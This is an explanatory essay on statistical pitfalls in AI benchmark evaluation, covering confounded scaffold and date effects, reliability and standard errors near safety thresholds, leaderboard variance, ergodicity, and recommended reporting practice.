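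A team can save money by running four of the eight, chosen so that each pair of conditions appears in every combination:

| Scaffold | Month | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| X | March | old |
| Y | March | new |
| X | June | new |
| Y | June | old |

The average for Y minus the average for X then estimates the scaffold's effect, but only if the month and the prompt don't interact. If the new prompt works better in June than in March, the estimate also includes that interaction.

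A hidden facet is harder to notice because it never varies. For example, the March–June team used only one prompt, one provider and one grading program. If Y happens to suit that prompt, its advantage will look general.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives another example in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance notes that providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities", for instance because they limit the context length or round the weights. A team that buys access from one provider will attribute the effects of that provider's choices to the model.

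A team can't distinguish some interactions from noise without repeating its tests. Suppose that, in one run with each scaffold, the model fails a task with X and solves it with Y. Y may have a tool that the task requires, or the model may solve the task half the time with either scaffold.

Two scaffolds are also too few to show how much scaffolds vary in general. If Y beats X by an average of eight points, the estimated standard deviation between scaffolds is 5.7 points. Even if the scores had no error and scaffold effects were normally distributed, the 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from 2.5 to 180 points on a 100-point scale. With eight scaffolds, it would run from about two-thirds to twice the estimate. The March–June team should therefore report the difference between X and Y and make no claim about scaffolds in general.

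### Ranking many models and describing one

A benchmark can rank models well and still leave a lot of doubt about any one of them. Its reliability depends on the models being compared as well as on the test.

Suppose every score has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 15²/(15² + 3.4²) = 0.95. If the comparison includes only leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability falls to 3²/(3² + 3.4²) = 0.44, although the test and its error are the same.

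School testing has long had this problem. The latest edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014), the main professional standards for testing in the United States, cautions that a reliability coefficient calculated from pupils in several grades makes a test look more reliable than it is. A leaderboard that mixes very small models with very large ones can likewise make its scores look more reliable than they are for choosing between the top two.

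Reliability also depends on how strong a model is. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the reliability at a particular level of ability:

reliability = 1 − 1/(information × variance between models)

The information is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving each one. Suppose there are 200 equally hard tasks and the variance between models is 0.40 on the log-odds scale. If a model has a 62% chance on each task, the information is 47 and the reliability is 0.95. If it has a 98% chance, the information is only 3.9 and the reliability falls to 0.36. The second model's percentage has a smaller standard error (1 point instead of 3.4), but the gaps between models shrink even more near the top of the percentage scale.

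Comparing a model with a safety threshold requires knowing the error of a single score. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that scores 65% or more on a 200-task test of dangerous capabilities. A model with a true rate of 66% would score below the threshold about 35% of the time. Its scores on two separate tests would fall on the same side of the threshold only about 54% of the time. Both figures would be the same even if the test had a reliability of 0.95 across fifty models. Under the 2014 *Standards*, test developers should estimate this kind of agreement whenever a score determines a classification, and report the standard error near the threshold.

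Those calculations include only the error from a limited number of tasks and runs. If the model's score also varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error rises to √(3.4² + 5²) = 6.0 points. A score of 62% would then have a 95% interval from about 50% to 74%.

There is more than one kind of standard error for a single score. The standard error of measurement shows how far observed scores scatter around the true score. The standard error of estimation applies when an evaluator estimates the true score from both the observed score and the group's average:

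estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Suppose the group's average is 56% and a model scores 62%. Its estimated true score is 61.7% in the varied group, where the reliability is 0.95, and 58.6% in the group of similar models, where it is 0.44. This adjustment can improve the estimates across a group on average. But if a safety threshold is applied to the adjusted score, a model could look less dangerous because its evaluator changed which other models were in the group. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors* reports that misinterpretations of these errors are widespread, even in authoritative sources on psychological measurement.

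### Four thousand related models

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a public leaderboard that scored open models on six benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 of its entries. Many were closely related, because submitters had taken a popular base model and trained it a little further, merged it with another model or rounded its weights.

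Counting models from the same family as independent makes conclusions look too certain. If 4,000 entries consist of 40 families with 100 members each, and half the variance in scores lies between families, the entries estimate an average only as precisely as about 79 unrelated models would, since 4,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 79.

Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in the leaderboard's scores as follows:

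| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions | 27.3% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark share is large because some benchmarks are much harder than others. That difference in difficulty doesn't affect a ranking if every model is tested on all six. "Contributor" groups entries by their source, and also reflects differences in documentation and availability. "Deployment type" covers choices made after the main training, such as tuning a model for chat.

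Contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variance, compared with 6.3% for architecture, deployment type and their interaction combined. When Hardy and colleagues also took account of model size, the difference nearly disappeared (7.8% compared with 7.7%).

Whether the contributor variance is noise depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which architecture is best should treat it as noise, because a skilled contributor can make an ordinary architecture look good. A company looking for good training methods should study it, because contributors differ partly in the methods they use.

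Hardy and colleagues then reranked the models by a general ability factor, estimated with a statistical model that accounted for size, tuning and contributor. The new order was broadly similar to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models originally in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

They attribute the large changes at the top of the ranking to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the change must be noise, because the highest of thousands of scores are likely to have benefited from luck. But the old ranking also averages six benchmarks, while the new one measures what they have in common, so a model that is exceptional at one benchmark can drop without its original score being wrong.

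The general factor depends on which models are included. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the same leaderboard and found that a factor extracted in the usual way was mostly a proxy for model size. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose steadily with size. They interpret the factor as an ability that grows with model size, whereas Kearns considers it a failure to separate ability from size and proposes a statistical model that estimates the two separately. On either interpretation, a leaderboard of models of a single size would probably produce a weaker or different factor.

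### Differences between models and changes within one

In a 2004 manifesto, the psychologist Peter Molenaar raised a more basic objection to describing individuals with group statistics. He argued that psychologists mostly study differences between people, although they often want to understand what happens within one person.

The two kinds of variation are certain to have the same structure only if the process is ergodic. In Molenaar's argument, this requires that the same statistical model hold for every person and that its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time. Both requirements often fail, because people react to the same event in different ways and change as they develop.

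For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow typists because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more errors. The difference between fast and slow typists is therefore a bad reason to advise someone to type faster in order to make fewer mistakes.

Model size explains a lot of the difference between entries on a leaderboard, but it can't explain why the same weights score 62% with one scaffold and 71% with another, because the size is the same in both cases.

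Molenaar's objection also applies to a finding in *AI Cartography*. Leaderboard entries with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, did better on the part of the score specific to following instructions and worse on the part specific to a test of "soft" reasoning. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning for the first ability may harm the second. But the leaderboard mostly compares different models, and those with a chat template may differ in other ways. To measure the effect of tuning, a researcher has to test the same model before and after it.

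Molenaar's objection has limits. Frozen weights running on unchanged software meet the requirement of constancy over time much better than people do. A group result may also hold for every individual even when the process isn't ergodic, and evaluators can check this by testing models one at a time. The objection also doesn't affect someone who only wants to pick the best model from a list, since that person needs only the differences between models.

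Claims about a single model, such as whether it stays below a safety threshold under different prompts, depend on how much that model's score varies. Evaluators can measure this directly by varying the prompt, the scaffold and the run.

### What a report should state

The 2014 *Standards* begin with the interpretation of a score. Test developers have to state the range of replications over which they evaluated reliability and why they chose it. Tests on two successive days count as replications for a trait, but not for a state such as mood. If someone interprets the difference between two scores, the developers should also provide the standard error of that difference. Under the *Standards*, it is unacceptable to state that a test's reliability is 0.90 without saying whom the developers tested, when, and with which versions.

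*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarises a February 2026 report that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy covers the larger population of similar questions. In a study of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The 3.4-point standard error calculated for the March score is for generalized accuracy, and would be too large for a claim about only those 200 tasks.

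NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate AI models' abilities and question difficulty together and separate prediction noise from question noise. They need more assumptions than a simple average, and NIST asks evaluators to disclose those assumptions.

Both documents require evaluators to say what their results should generalise to. The *Standards* cover more kinds of variation, since their replications can differ in occasion, rater and testing context as well as in questions. They also ask for separate reliability analyses when test conditions vary in important ways, which seems to include a change of scaffold. NIST's two measures differ only in the questions they cover, so the March–June team could correctly report 71% as generalized accuracy without mentioning its scaffold. But the *Standards* assume that the same person takes the test each time, and they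 have no rule for an endpoint whose weights may have changed.

A more sophisticated statistical model couldn't show how much each effect contributed to the March–June difference. Suppose the team fits a Bayesian model that starts by assuming the scaffold effect, the date effect and their interaction are equally likely to be large. Leaving chance aside, it will assign three points to each, entirely because of that assumption.

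Good records at least let later evaluators run the missing tests. NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, and the settings for prompts, sampling and scoring, and keeping complete logs, which make a paired comparison possible. Its guidance doesn't cover interpreting the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft companion guide that covers analysing and reporting results.

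Taken together, these documents suggest what the March–June team should put in its report:

| What to state | What the team would write |
|---|---|
| Object of measurement | the complete system in each month, including its scaffold |
| Conditions that changed | scaffold, and anything that changed at the endpoint between March and June |
| Conditions held constant | 200 tasks, one prompt, one provider, one grading program |
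| Intended generalization | similar programming tasks, with this prompt and these two systems |
| Repetition | one run per task, so chance and task-specific effects can't be separated |
| Error | 3.4 and 3.2 points for the scores, and a paired standard error for the difference |
| Selection | how many other prompts and scaffolds the team tried before choosing these |
| Records | dated model versions, code, settings and the result for every task |
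| Unsupported claims | that the model improved, or that Y is better than X |

If the team has room for only one sentence, it could write: "Our June system solved 71% of 200 tasks and our March system solved 62%, but we changed the scaffold between the tests and can't say how much of the gain came from the model."
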